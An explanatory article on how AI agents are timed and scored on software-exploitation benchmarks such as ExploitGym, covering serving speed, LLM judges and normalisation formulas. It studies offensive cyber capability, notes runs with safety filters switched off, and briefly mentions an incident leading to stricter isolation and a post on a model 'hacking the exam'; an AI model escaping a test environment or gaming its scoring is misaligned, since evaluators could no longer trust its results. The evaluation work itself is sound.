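# Time-normalised budgets for comparing AI models on exploitation tasks

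## What is an exploitation task, and what does a budget limit?

An exploitation task tests whether an AI agent can attack software. The evaluator gives the agent an isolated copy of a piece of software with a known flaw, and the agent has to turn the flaw into an attack whose effect a program can check. A benchmark collects dozens or hundreds of these tasks, sets a fixed budget for each, often a couple of hours, and counts how many the agent solves. The count informs judgements about how much a new model would help an attacker or a defender. But it depends on the size of the budget and on how fast a company's computers deliver the model's text, so evaluators have begun to rescale running times before they compare models.

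### Vulnerability, trigger, exploit

CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate a security policy. Finding an input that triggers the flaw is a further step, and using the flaw to gain something is another. In a vending machine, for example, the vulnerability could be a fault in the coin counter. A sequence of buttons that makes the display freeze is a triggering input. A customer might find it by accident, and it proves that the fault is real, but it doesn't produce a free drink. An exploit is a procedure that reliably produces a drink without payment.

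In practice, people use the term more loosely than this. CERT/CC counts a program as an exploit even if it only demonstrates that a vulnerability exists. Benchmark designers now require more. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) points out that a proof of concept shows only that a bug is reproducible or reachable, not whether an attacker could do harm with it. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 898 flaws that the software's maintainers have since repaired, gives the agent a triggering input at the start and tests the work that follows.

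### One attempt from start to finish

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between the model, the harness and the agent. The model is the language model alone, which keeps no memory between calls and cannot act. The harness is the software around the model that runs its commands and manages the input it receives at each step. The agent is the model and harness working together in a loop.

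An attempt begins when the harness starts a container, a sealed software environment that is the same for every run, and gives the model a written task. In ExploitGym, the task includes the program's source code, a description of the flaw, the triggering input and instructions for reaching a running copy of the target. The model reads this as tokens, units of text that are often parts of words. It then writes its own tokens, usually some reasoning followed by a request to run a command, such as one to compile the program or search its source. In coding agents, the harness parses the request, runs the command inside the container, collects the output and returns it to the model, which decides on the next command (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *AgentCgroup*).

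Each such exchange is called a turn, and an attempt can take hundreds of turns. In ExploitGym, the average number of model calls per task ranged from 54 to 444, depending on the model.

The loop can stop in four ways.

- Success: the agent produces the proof that the benchmark demands.
- Surrender: the model decides that the flaw is not exploitable and stops with budget left. Wang and colleagues saw this often with Claude Opus 4.7, whose attempts lasted 14 minutes on average out of a permitted two hours.
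- Refusal: the model declines on safety grounds. GPT-5.4 did so 36 times and GLM-5.1 did so 23 times, although the researchers had arranged for the providers' own safety filters to be off.
- Cut-off: the budget runs out and the harness ends the attempt.

The last three are all recorded as failures, but a larger budget directly affects only the cut-off attempts, some of which might have succeeded with another hour.

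### Where the time goes

The real time that an attempt takes is a sum:

attempt time = model generation + tool execution + waiting

How a run's time divides between the model and its tools varies widely. Zheng and colleagues timed 144 runs of a coding agent on software repair tasks. The model's own work took 40–45% of the time, tools took 13–24%, and starting up the container and the agent took the remaining 31–48%, so it matters whether an evaluator starts the clock before or after start-up. Excluding start-up, tools took about 20% of the time for one of the two models and 35% for the other, and from 0% to 86% in individual runs. *OSWorld-Human* (2025), a study of agents that operate a desktop computer through screenshots and clicks, reports that planning and reflection, both calls to a large model, took 76–96% of one agent's time. Neither study covers exploitation, where an agent may spend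 a long time compiling a large program or hardly any, so these figures give only a sense of the range.

How much a faster model can gain depends on how time is split between tool delays and generation. *Timely Machine* (2026) describes the two extremes. If tool delays are much longer than generation, the number of rounds an agent gets is roughly the time budget divided by the tool delay per round, and the model's speed hardly matters. If tools are nearly instantaneous, the number of tokens the model writes determines almost all of the time used.

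Waiting is the part that depends least on the agent. The UK AI Security Institute's *Setting Limits*, part of the documentation for its evaluation software Inspect, lists what counts as waiting: queueing for a connection to the model or for a free container, retrying a request that the provider rejected for exceeding a rate limit, pausing before the retry, and holding a command until a person approves it. An evaluator who runs two hundred attempts at once may wait much longer than one who runs ten.

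### Why evaluators set budgets, and the four kinds

Evaluators cap attempts partly to control cost. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 cost an estimated $34.55 per task, or about $31,000 for one pass through the benchmark. Without a cap, the cost would have no upper limit because, as UK AISI warns, a stuck model may keep trying with no realistic chance of success, and a command may hang indefinitely.

A stated budget also lets another laboratory repeat the test under the same conditions, though the results will not be identical. Zheng and colleagues ran one coding task three times with the same model and recorded times of 402, 222 and 259 seconds; a 300-second limit would have cut off only the first run. On a set of scientific tasks, Wiedmann and colleagues attributed about 54% of the variance in scores to differences between runs of the same configuration.

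In security, speed also matters in itself. Defenders can use a working exploit to judge how severe a flaw is and which repairs should come first, and attackers who can build one can attack at lower cost. Both have reason to care whether building an exploit takes an hour or a week.

Four kinds of budget are in common use, and each leaves something uncapped.

| Budget | What the harness counts | What can still grow |
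|---|---|---|
| Wall-clock time | Real time since the attempt began | Tokens, turns and spending, if the model runs fast |
| Tokens | Text the model writes and, in some studies, text it reads | Time in tools and queues |
| Turns | Exchanges between model and environment | The length of each reply and of each command's run |
| Money | Tokens multiplied by the provider's prices | Time, and the cost of the machines that run the tools |

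These definitions involve choices that are easy to miss, such as which time to count. Inspect, for example, has a time limit that counts all elapsed time and a working limit that subtracts the waiting described above. The subtraction is imperfect because the software cannot detect all the work that goes on during a wait, so UK AISI advises evaluators to set an ordinary time limit as a backstop.

A token budget may or may not count what the model reads. The harness sends the model the conversation so far at every turn, so input adds up quickly. Fifty turns with a 20,000-token conversation use a million input tokens, however little the model writes. Inspect counts all tokens by default, but an evaluator can set it to count only output or a weighted mix, such as a tenth of the input plus all of the output. Two studies with "a million-token budget" may therefore have allowed very different amounts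 of work.

A budget can also limit the number of turns, but the definition of a turn varies. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), a benchmark of 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, allows 300 turns per attempt and defines a turn as one round of model thinking plus one tool call. In Inspect, a turn is one model generation, which may request several tools. Neither definition fixes how much the model writes before it acts, and Lee and Brumley measured roughly threefold differences in output tokens per turn between models.

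A money budget depends on each model's prices. Inspect requires four prices per model, for input, output, writing cached input, and reading cached input. Cached input is text that the provider has stored from an earlier request and usually charges less to process again. When a provider changes its prices, the same budget buys a different amount of work from the same model.

### Serving speed

Serving speed is the rate, in output tokens per second, at which a provider's system delivers a model's text. Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* divides the number of output tokens, including reasoning tokens, by the time from sending the request to receiving the last token. Time spent in tools between requests does not count. The company, which benchmarks AI services, adopted this definition on 3 November 2026. Its earlier measure left out the wait for the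 first token, so speeds published before and after that date are not directly comparable.

The same model can run at different speeds depending on the chips, how many customers' requests are batched together, and how busy the service is. Anthropic's *Fast mode* charges a higher price for up to 2.5 times as many output tokens per second from the same model, with no change in capability, according to the company. It doesn't shorten the delay before the first token, so an agent with long inputs and short replies benefits less. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol runs up to 14 times as fast on Cerebras chips as on the standard service, reaching up to 750 tokens per second. Speed can also change during an evaluation. According to the documentation for OpenAI's own *Fast mode*, which is cheaper than Ultrafast and faster than standard, some requests may drop back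 to standard speed if a customer's traffic rises too quickly.

Models with openly published weights show the widest spread, because anyone with the hardware can serve them. Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* compares 15 providers of one such model. The model's generation time per benchmark task ranges from 0.9 minutes at Cerebras to 86 minutes at DeepInfra. The 86-minute figure is partly an artefact, because Artificial Analysis counts a failed request as a speed of zero and nearly a third of DeepInfra's requests failed. The next slowest provider takes 16.6 minutes, still about 18 times as long as Cerebras. Accuracy also varied between providers, from 78% to 104% of a reference service's, so changing provider can alter the quality of the answers as well as the speed.

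An invented example shows what this does to a benchmark. Models A and B can both solve a task, and each needs 432,000 output tokens and 30 minutes of tool time. A's provider delivers 50 tokens per second and B's delivers 150. There is no waiting time.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 2 h 24 min | 48 min |
| Tools | 30 min | 30 min |
| Total | 2 h 54 min | 1 h 18 min |
| Result under a two-hour limit | Cut off | Solved |

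A would also solve the task if it ran on B's hardware, with no change to the model. The threefold difference in speed would shorten the attempt by a factor of only 2.2, because the tools would take as long as before. At 750 tokens per second, the writing would take under ten minutes, and the tools would take up most of the attempt.

Differences of this order occur in practice. In ExploitGym, dividing the average time per task by the average number of model calls gives about 11 seconds per call for GPT-5.5 and 29 for GLM-5.1, including tool use and waiting. In ExploitBench, models that reached the same stage of a task differed about twofold in turns taken and more than tenfold in wall-clock time. Lee and Brumley also attribute an eightfold spread in turns between models under ExploitGym's two-hour limit to the clock. I think this overstates the clock's effect, because the low end of the spread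 is Claude Opus 4.7, which mostly gave up early. Without that model, the spread is about 2.5-fold.

The table credits B with a solve and A with a failure because B runs on faster hardware. That difference is relevant to estimating how soon an attacker could have a working exploit, provided that the attacker could get access to the faster hardware. It doesn't show which model is better at exploitation, since the two are equally good at this task.

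## How does a benchmark decide that a task counts as solved?

Whether an agent finishes in time depends on the benchmark's definition of finishing as well as on serving speed. ExploitGym is a good case to study because its designers published their success rule and tested how well it works. AI companies also use it. In July 2026, Anthropic added it to the security tests it reports for new models. According to Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026), researchers at UC Berkeley and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy had separately begun planning such a test before they teamed up, along with UC Santa Barbara and Arizona State University. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on the design and provided access to models.

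### The tasks and the test conditions

Of the 898 tasks, 520 involve userspace software, meaning programs that run outside the kernel, the core of the operating system. These tasks come from 161 projects, including the video tool FFmpeg and the encryption library OpenSSL. Another 185 involve V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and the remaining 193 involve the Linux kernel.

How a flaw was found affects how likely it is to be exploitable. Fuzzers, programs that feed software malformed input until something breaks, found many of the flaws. People found others, for example by auditing code. Some of the kernel tasks come from kernelCTF, a Google programme to which researchers submit working exploits, so those flaws are known to be exploitable. A crash found by a fuzzer may not be.

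The agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw, the input that triggers it, the build scripts, the compiled program and the script that launches the program. By default, Wang and colleagues withhold the patch that repaired the flaw, because it would reveal the cause. The agent develops its attack in its own container, with four processor cores and 8 GB of memory, and then sends the attack to a separate running target. It can repeat this and reset the target to a clean state. A "single attempt" in ExploitGym is therefore one session of up to two hours of wall-clock time, during which the agent may fail against the target many times.

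For the main results, the researchers switched off standard defences such as address randomisation, which places a program's memory at unpredictable addresses so that an attacker doesn't know which ones to target. They then switched the defences back on and had each model retry the tasks it had solved. Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected partners, fell from 157 solves to 45. GPT-5.5 fell from 120 to 21, GPT-5.4 fell from 54 to 3, and the other four models solved nothing. The counts with defences on may be slightly low, because the models didn't retry tasks they had failed with defences off. But the drop is large enough that nobody should read the main results as success rates against well-defended software.

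The counts were also measured on models running without their providers' safety filters. When the researchers turned OpenAI's default filters back on for GPT-5.5, the filters blocked 88.2% of attempts before the agent ran a command. In the remaining attempts, the agent never got past exploring the target. GPT-5.5 could therefore score 120 or zero, depending on whether the filters are on.

### A flag, then a judge

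An attempt has to pass two checks to count as a solve. The agent must first submit the flag, a secret value that the target generates and stores where the agent has no legitimate way to read it. To get the flag, the agent has to run code with privileges that the target should never have granted. The scorer only has to compare the submitted value with the real one. Solve counts mean little if an agent can reach answers or systems outside the test. After an incident in July 2026, OpenAI moved its ExploitGym runs to a new implementation in isolated environments, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026).

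A correct flag proves that the agent broke in, but not how. Real software often has several flaws, some easier to exploit than the one in the task, and a model may remember a published attack on an old version. In the second check, another AI agent therefore acts as a judge. It examines the full record of the attempt and the files that the attacking agent produced, and decides whether the attack depended on the intended flaw.

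The agent's prompt includes this requirement. *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, a July 2026 blog post whose author corresponded with the benchmark's designers, reproduces part of that prompt. The exploit has to gain something substantial from the given flaw, such as leaked information or access to memory that should be off limits. An agent fails if it only triggers the flaw and then breaks in another way. It also fails if it gets most of the way to running its own code but doesn't succeed. ExploitBench, by contrast, gives partial credit for intermediate steps.

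### How reliable is the judge?

Wang and colleagues tested two judges: GPT-5.5 in Codex CLI, OpenAI's harness, and Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness. Two of the researchers independently labelled 59 attempts, settled their disagreements, and excluded one attempt that neither could decide. The agent had used the intended flaw in 30 of the remaining 58. The GPT-5.5 judge matched the human label in all 58 cases and the Claude judge in 56. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect, was 1.00 for the GPT-5.5 judge and 0.931 for the Claude judge. In both of its errors, the Claude judge accepted an attack that had used an unrelated flaw.

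In the actual scoring, both judges assessed each captured flag, and people decided the cases where the judges disagreed. The judges agreed on 294 of 313 attempts (93.9%), slightly less often than in the validation sample, where they agreed on 56 of 58 (96.6%). The 19 disagreements split roughly evenly, so neither judge was clearly more lenient.

The 313 attempts don't include the runs of Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic carried out itself and only the Claude judge scored. The highest count in the study, Mythos Preview's 157 solves, therefore depends on a single judge, built on a model from the same company, whose known errors would raise the count. The effect is probably small. If the judge wrongly accepts 2 in every 28 attacks that used another flaw, about five of the 157 solves are wrong. A sample of 28 is also compatible with an error rate as high as about 24%, but the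 corrected count would then be about 135, still above GPT-5.5's 120.

### Results after two hours

The table gives the results without defences. Calls are requests to the model.

| Model | Solves | Userspace / V8 / kernel | Flags | Mean minutes, solved tasks | Mean minutes, all tasks | Mean calls, solved tasks | Mean calls, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 107 / 38 / 12 | 226 | 54.7 | 102.1 | 225.5 | 289.3 |
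| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 71 / 27 / 22 | 210 | 49.6 | 69.8 | 256.8 | 375.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 38 / 15 / 1 | 65 | 51.1 | 103.5 | 220.1 | 443.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 12 / 2 / 1 | 36 | 18.1 | 66.7 | 102.3 | 285.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 10 / 2 / 0 | 18 | 51.1 | 75.6 | 169.5 | 174.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 4 / 3 / 0 | 9 | 22.1 | 14.4 | 102.0 | 54.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 4 / 0 / 0 | 11 | 63.3 | 118.0 | 148.6 | 245.6 |

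Newer models have passed these scores. *GLM-5.3*, the Chinese company Z.ai's page for its model of that name, lists two-hour counts of up to 216 on a slightly smaller set of tasks.

Userspace tasks make up 58% of the tasks, so they largely determine the total score. Mythos Preview leads on userspace and V8 tasks, but GPT-5.5 solved 22 kernel tasks to Mythos Preview's 12. Mythos Preview scores 17.5% and GPT-5.5 13.4% when every task has equal weight, and they would score 15.8% and 13.2% if the three domains had equal weight instead.

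Raw counts can also give a false idea of which tasks are hard. For the three strongest models, only the kernel tasks are clearly harder than the others. Mythos Preview solved 20.6% of the userspace tasks and 20.5% of the V8 tasks, while GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 did slightly better on V8 than on userspace (14.6% and 13.7% for GPT-5.5). Wang and colleagues describe V8 as substantially harder than userspace, and all the models did solve fewer V8 tasks, but there are also far fewer V8 tasks to solve.

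The models ran under slightly different conditions. Each used a harness that its developer recommends, so the table compares pairs of model and harness. Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, write that all models received identical prompts, but Wang and colleagues write that Mythos Preview also had a file of instructions. Neither account gives a way to estimate the file's effect.

Luck also affects the score, because each model had only one attempt per task. The share of tasks solved this way is called pass@1. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), the newsletter of the lab behind the benchmark, gives Mythos Preview's two-hour count as 127 when it describes a six-hour test. That is 30 below the count in the table, and the newsletter doesn't explain the difference. Chance or a change in the set-up could account for some of it. Either way, a lead of a few solves is weak evidence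 that one model is better than another.

### Flags or solves?

The two leading models are much closer when compared by flags instead of solves. Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 by 37 solves but by only 16 flags, 226 to 210. As a share of all 898 tasks, those leads are 4.1 and 1.8 percentage points. The gap is smaller in flags because GPT-5.5 captured 90 of its flags through a flaw other than the intended one, compared with 69 for Mythos Preview.

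The choice also changes how fast the models seem to be improving. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, solves rose by a factor of 2.2 and flags by a factor of 3.2. Flags rose faster because GPT-5.5 used the intended flaw in only 57% of its break-ins, compared with 83% for GPT-5.4.

Wang and colleagues read through the off-target attempts. Most often, the agent had found a more useful flaw close to the given one and switched to it. More rarely, it had concluded that the given flaw was unusable and looked for another, sometimes by running its own fuzzer. The researchers consider this an important capability in its own right, but they use solves as their main measure because solves test every agent on the same problem and suit a defender who wants to know how dangerous a particular flaw is.

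That is a good reason to prefer solves when the question is about a particular flaw. But an attacker rarely cares which flaw works, so the flag count is closer to what the agent could do to the software as a whole. Solves also mix ability with obedience, because an agent that could have used the intended flaw but took an easier route gets the same zero as one that could not have used it. Mythos Preview had 31% more solves than GPT-5.5 but captured only 8% more flags, so a claim that it is "a third better" at exploitation would hold only for solves.

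### What is inside the zeros

The attempts that scored zero include ones where the model gave up, refused, ran out of time or broke in through the wrong flaw. The published figures allow a rough breakdown for the two leading models. Wang and colleagues report that Mythos Preview ran out of time on 24% of tasks and GPT-5.5 on 36%. The last row of the table gives the remainder, assuming that no attempt that captured a flag also ran out of time.

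| Outcome | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Solved | 157 | 120 |
| Captured the flag through another flaw | 69 | 90 |
| Ran out of time | about 216 | about 323 |
| Stopped earlier without a flag | about 456 | about 365 |

For both models, the largest group of failures is attempts that ended before the time limit. The average times in the results table imply that these attempts lasted about 39 minutes on average for GPT-5.5 and about 109 minutes for Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 typically stopped with well over an hour left, while Mythos Preview had used most of its time. But the share of time-outs alone would suggest that the limit constrained GPT-5.5 more.

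Refusals make little difference to these results. If GPT-5.4 had solved the 36 tasks it refused at the same rate as the other tasks, it would have gained about two solves. Giving up early could have a larger effect. Claude Opus 4.7 often did so and solved fewer tasks than its predecessor, Opus 4.6, but it is unclear from the count whether it was also less able.

### Some tasks may have no solution

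Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of their tasks may be impossible, because not every flaw can be turned into an exploit, and that they don't have a working exploit for every task. The highest achievable score is therefore unknown. *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident* reports an estimate, given by the benchmark's designers by email, that 60–70% of the tasks are solvable with the defences off. The share is probably lower with the defences on.

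On 898 tasks, this estimate would put the maximum at roughly 540 to 630. Mythos Preview's 157 solves would then be 25–29% of the solvable tasks, compared with 17.5% of the whole set. But the estimate is informal, and the solves so far confirm only part of it. Within two hours, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 together solved 186 tasks, 91 of which both solved, and the other models brought the total to 190. Including the six-hour runs raised it to 239. The highest count on Z.ai's page, also from a six-hour limit, is 293, so at least that many tasks are solvable. The other 250 or more in the estimate depend on the designers' judgement.

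Impossible tasks don't change the order of the models, but they lower every percentage. They also make zeros harder to interpret. An agent that examines a flaw that can't be exploited for ten minutes and correctly gives up has done what a good human analyst would do, but it scores no better than an agent that gives up on a solvable task. A time-out on an impossible task also doesn't mean that the limit was too short, because more time wouldn't have helped.

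### From 898 tasks to 869

The task set has also changed since the first results. Huang (2026), in *When the Model Cheats by Hacking the Exam*, notes that version 1.0 of the public release contains 869 of the 898 tasks. Neither the post nor Z.ai's page, which also uses the smaller set, explains why the other 29 were removed, and the reason affects how old scores compare with new ones. If the 29 were broken or impossible, no model loses any solves and every percentage rises slightly. But if a model had solved some of them, its old count is too high for the new set.

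The table shows the range of possible results, from those if the model had solved none of the 29 removed tasks to those if it had solved all of them.

| Model | Share of 898 | Share of 869, no solves removed | Share of 869, 29 solves removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (157) | 17.5% | 18.1% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.5 (120) | 13.4% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

The outcome in the last column is very unlikely. If the 29 tasks were a random selection, Mythos Preview would lose about five solves and GPT-5.5 about four, and their percentages would hardly change. Removing the tasks therefore matters mainly when two scores are close. Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 solved 105 of the 869 tasks in two hours, or 12.1%, which falls inside GPT-5.5's range. GLM-5.3 would come out ahead on the same 869 tasks only if GPT-5.5 had solved at least 16 of the 29 removed tasks. That is improbable, so GPT-5.5 most likely still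 leads. The time limits are a bigger obstacle to the comparison, because GPT-5.5 had two hours of real time, while Z.ai adjusted GLM-5.3's time for the model's speed.

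## How is running time normalised across models?

Wang and colleagues stopped GPT-5.5 after two hours of real time, regardless of how fast OpenAI's servers ran that day. When Z.ai tested GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it applied the limit to normalised time, which is how long each attempt would have taken at the speed the public gets. OpenAI also rescales its running times, but only after enforcing the limit, and this order can change which attempts count as solves.

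### Z.ai's formula

In a footnote to its results for *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai says its two-hour and six-hour ExploitGym budgets count the time taken by model requests, rescaled by a tokens-per-second rate for each model, plus the time taken by everything else. It took the rates from Artificial Analysis: 115 tokens per second for GLM-5.3, 40 for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and 47 for Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max. All three models ran in Claude Code at the highest reasoning setting. Z.ai describes this rescaling only for ExploitGym, and gives plain timeouts of several hours for other benchmarks in the same table, such as Terminal-Bench.

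Z.ai doesn't write out the calculation. The natural reading is:

normalised time = output tokens / public serving speed + other time

Artificial Analysis, the company that supplied the speeds, already uses a similar calculation. Its *Benchmarking Methodology* defines "time per task" as the number of tokens a model writes divided by its output speed. The company prefers this to timing its own test runs because the result reflects the speed of a representative public service. Its version does not include the time tools take to run.

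The footnote also allows a second reading, in which Z.ai scaled the measured time by the ratio of two speeds:

normalised time = measured model time × (test speed / public speed) + other time

The two formulas give the same result if Z.ai calculated the test speed separately for each attempt, because time multiplied by speed is then the number of tokens. They give different results if the test speed is an average over the whole evaluation. Suppose the test server averages 200 tokens per second, but one attempt runs at only 160 and takes about 42 minutes to write 400,000 tokens. At a public speed of 115 tokens per second, the first formula gives 58 minutes of model time and the second gives 72. The second is more accurate if the attempt was slow because the conversation was long, since the public service would have slowed down too. The first is more accurate if the test server was busy. The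 rest of this section uses the first formula.

### A worked example

At 115 tokens per second, GLM-5.3 takes 3,478 seconds, or 58 minutes, to generate 400,000 output tokens. An attempt that also uses 20 minutes of tool time takes 78 minutes in total. The same attempt takes more than twice as long at the other two speeds.

| | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | Qwen3.8 Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public speed (tokens per second) | 115 | 40 | 47 |
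| Generation | 58 min | 167 min | 142 min |
| Tools | 20 min | 20 min | 20 min |
| Normalised time | 78 min | 187 min | 162 min |
| Result under a two-hour limit | Solved | Cut off | Cut off |

The formula also gives the maximum number of tokens a model can write before the time limit. Two hours is 7,200 seconds, so GLM-5.3 can write 7,200 × 115 = 828,000 tokens if no time is spent on tools.

| Largest number of output tokens | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | Qwen3.8 Max |
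|---|---|---|---|
| Two hours, no tool time | 828,000 | 288,000 | 338,400 |
| Two hours, 20 minutes of tools | 690,000 | 240,000 | 282,000 |
| Six hours, no tool time | 2,484,000 | 864,000 | 1,015,200 |

A two-hour limit in normalised time therefore gives each model a different token budget, and any time its tools use reduces that budget. GLM-5.3 gets 2.9 times as many tokens as Kimi K3, so Kimi K3 needs its six-hour budget to write about as much as GLM-5.3 can write in two hours.

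Normalisation removes the effect of test server speed from the recorded time. If one laboratory ran the Kimi K3 attempt on a fast private cluster at 200 tokens per second, the attempt would take 53 minutes of real time. If another ran it on a crowded service at 20 tokens per second, it would take almost six hours. Both laboratories would record a normalised time of 187 minutes.

Differences in public serving speed remain after normalisation. If models A and B in the earlier example had public speeds of 50 and 150 tokens per second, A would still fail and B would still succeed. Whether a comparison should reward speed at all is a separate question.

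The formula also doesn't adjust tool time, so the evaluator's machines still affect the result. ExploitGym fixes the number of processor cores, but a core on a new server compiles a program faster than one on an old server. Z.ai calls the second term "non-API overhead" and doesn't list what it contains. If Z.ai calculated it as total time minus model time, it would include time spent waiting for a free container and starting it. The pause before retrying a rejected request could be counted in either term.

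### OpenAI applies the limit first

OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (June 2026) says that the company ran ExploitGym on an "alpha" version of its API that delivers text faster than the public one. The two-hour and six-hour limits applied in real time during the run. OpenAI afterwards rescaled the durations to public speed, which put some of them over the limits. It repeated this explanation when it released the model to everyone in July.

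A second invented example shows why the order matters. A model runs at 150 tokens per second on the test service and 75 on the public one, and an attempt needs 600,000 tokens and 20 minutes of tool use.

| | Test service | Public service |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 67 min | 133 min |
| Tools | 20 min | 20 min |
| Total | 87 min | 153 min |

The agent finishes after 87 minutes, so OpenAI's procedure records a solve and later assigns it a normalised time of 153 minutes. Z.ai's procedure counts the same attempt as a failure because its normalised time passes the two-hour limit before the agent finishes.

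The extra allowance can be large. If the test service is *k* times as fast as the public one and an attempt spends *t* minutes in tools, an attempt that uses all 120 real minutes has a normalised time of:

*t* + *k* × (120 − *t*)

With *k* = 2 and *t* = 20, a "two-hour" count would include solves that would take a public customer up to 220 minutes.

A slow test service has the opposite effect, and rescaling afterwards cannot correct it. At 50 tokens per second, the 400,000-token attempt from the first example takes 153 minutes, so a real-time limit cuts it off. At a public speed of 75 tokens per second, it would have finished in 109 minutes, but the evaluator cannot know from the interrupted run that it would have succeeded. With a fast service, the evaluator has the complete record and can drop every solve whose normalised time is over the limit. OpenAI could therefore work out a solve count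 under Z.ai's rule from the runs it already has.

OpenAI's notes don't give the speed of the alpha service or the number of late solves, which may be large. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) presents results as curves across reasoning settings, which control how much the model thinks. If each time on a chart is an average for one setting, a time above two hours means the typical attempt at that setting took longer than that, not just a few slow ones.

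It is also unclear which public speed OpenAI used. In its note on ExploitGym, OpenAI refers to the speed of the public API. In a general note on the same page, it says it estimates running times by simulating them at "fast API speeds", using tool calls, input tokens and output tokens. These could be two different speeds, since OpenAI sells faster service at a higher price. For ExploitBench, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the July release page, omits the chart of running times because the company considers its estimates unreliable there.

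### Two methods in one table

GPT-5.6 Sol has the highest ExploitGym counts in Z.ai's table, with 216 solves in two hours and 293 in six. OpenAI reports 24.9% and 33.7%, which come to the same counts on 869 tasks. Z.ai almost certainly took them from OpenAI, so its table lists counts under a normalised limit next to counts under a real-time limit on an unusually fast service, with no warning to the reader. The table also includes GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, but the footnote gives no timing method for their ExploitGym counts.

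The mismatch favours Sol. OpenAI also reports the "peak" pass rate across reasoning settings, while Z.ai ran each model once at the highest setting. This favours Sol too, because the best of several noisy results tends to be a little too high, and a slow model might solve more tasks at a lower setting, where it would write less before the limit. According to Artificial Analysis' page on *GLM-5.3*, the model wrote 135 million tokens on the site's general test suite at the highest setting and 63 million at the low one, where it also scored lower.

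These differences probably don't explain Sol's lead over GLM-5.3. Sol has about twice as many two-hour solves, so it would have to lose more than half of them for GLM-5.3 to match it. However, that ratio is not a reliable measure of the gap.

Two results for GPT-5.5 give a rough idea of how much the set-up can change a score. OpenAI reports 15.1%, or about 131 of 869 tasks, while Wang and colleagues counted 120 solves on the full set of 898. The faster service, the choice of the best reasoning setting, or chance could explain the extra solves.

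### Where the public speed comes from

Everything in the formula except the public speed comes from the evaluator's logs. Since Z.ai's test, Artificial Analysis has changed how it measures that speed.

In August 2026, the company measured headline speed using prompts of about 10,000 input tokens, excluded the wait for the first token, and reported the median over the previous 72 hours. Since November, the headline speed has included that wait and has been an equally weighted average over four kinds of work: single prompts of about 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens, and agentic tasks with tool calls over several turns. The company runs the tests every six hours, sends many requests at once to imitate normal use, and averages the results over five days.

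The agentic tasks make the new figure a better match for ExploitGym, where the model also works over many turns. But the figure is still an average of four parts, three of which are made up of single prompts.

The old method also counted tokens in a way that may not fit Z.ai's formula. Models split text into tokens differently, but Artificial Analysis used to count every model's output with one of OpenAI's tokenisers, the programs that do the splitting. If Z.ai counted tokens with GLM-5.3's own tokeniser, it divided a number of GLM-5.3 tokens by a speed measured in OpenAI tokens. If GLM-5.3's tokeniser split the same text into 10% more tokens than OpenAI's, the calculated generation time would be 10% too long, and the 58 minutes in the worked example should have been 53. Artificial Analysis now uses the counts that each provider reports, so anyone who applies the formula to current speeds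 avoids the mismatch.

A model's published speed usually comes from its creator's own API. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* lists 11 providers for that model, and GLM-5.3 has 24, but each model's normalised time depends on the speed of only one provider. This gives the creator some influence over the result, because a company that adds computers to its public service in the week when an evaluator looks up the speed gets a larger token allowance for the same model. Artificial Analysis prohibits providers from treating its test traffic better than other traffic, and it compares results from separate accounts to catch violations. Its rules allow a provider to add capacity for all customers, which benefits them.

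Even one company's API may offer a model at several speeds. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi* lists Kimi K3.1 Pro and Kimi K3.1 Pro High Speed with the same score on its general test suite, but with 38.6 and 16.3 minutes per task. The names and equal scores suggest that they are the same model. An evaluator who chose the faster version would allow it about 2.4 times as many tokens in two hours. GPT-5.6 Sol runs at up to 750 tokens per second on Cerebras chips, so it could generate up to 5.4 million tokens in that time. A normalised result therefore needs the name of the service as well as the model.

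### Published speeds change

Other sources besides Z.ai have published speeds for these three models. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives 90 tokens per second for GLM-5.3, while Artificial Analysis' Japanese comparison page, *GLM-5.3 (max)とGLM-5.2 (max)*, gives 70. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, an article from the model's launch in July, gives 62 for Kimi K3. Only Qwen3.8 Max has a stable speed, at 46 in Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 Max vs. GPT-5.1 (high)*, though a September release of the model reached 66.

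The next table applies these speeds to the worked example of 400,000 tokens and 20 minutes of tools.

| Model | Speed (tokens per second) | Normalised time | Most tokens in two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 115 (used by Z.ai) | 78 min | 828,000 |
| GLM-5.3 | 90 | 94 min | 648,000 |
| GLM-5.3 | 70 | 115 min | 504,000 |
| Kimi K3 | 40 (used by Z.ai) | 187 min | 288,000 |
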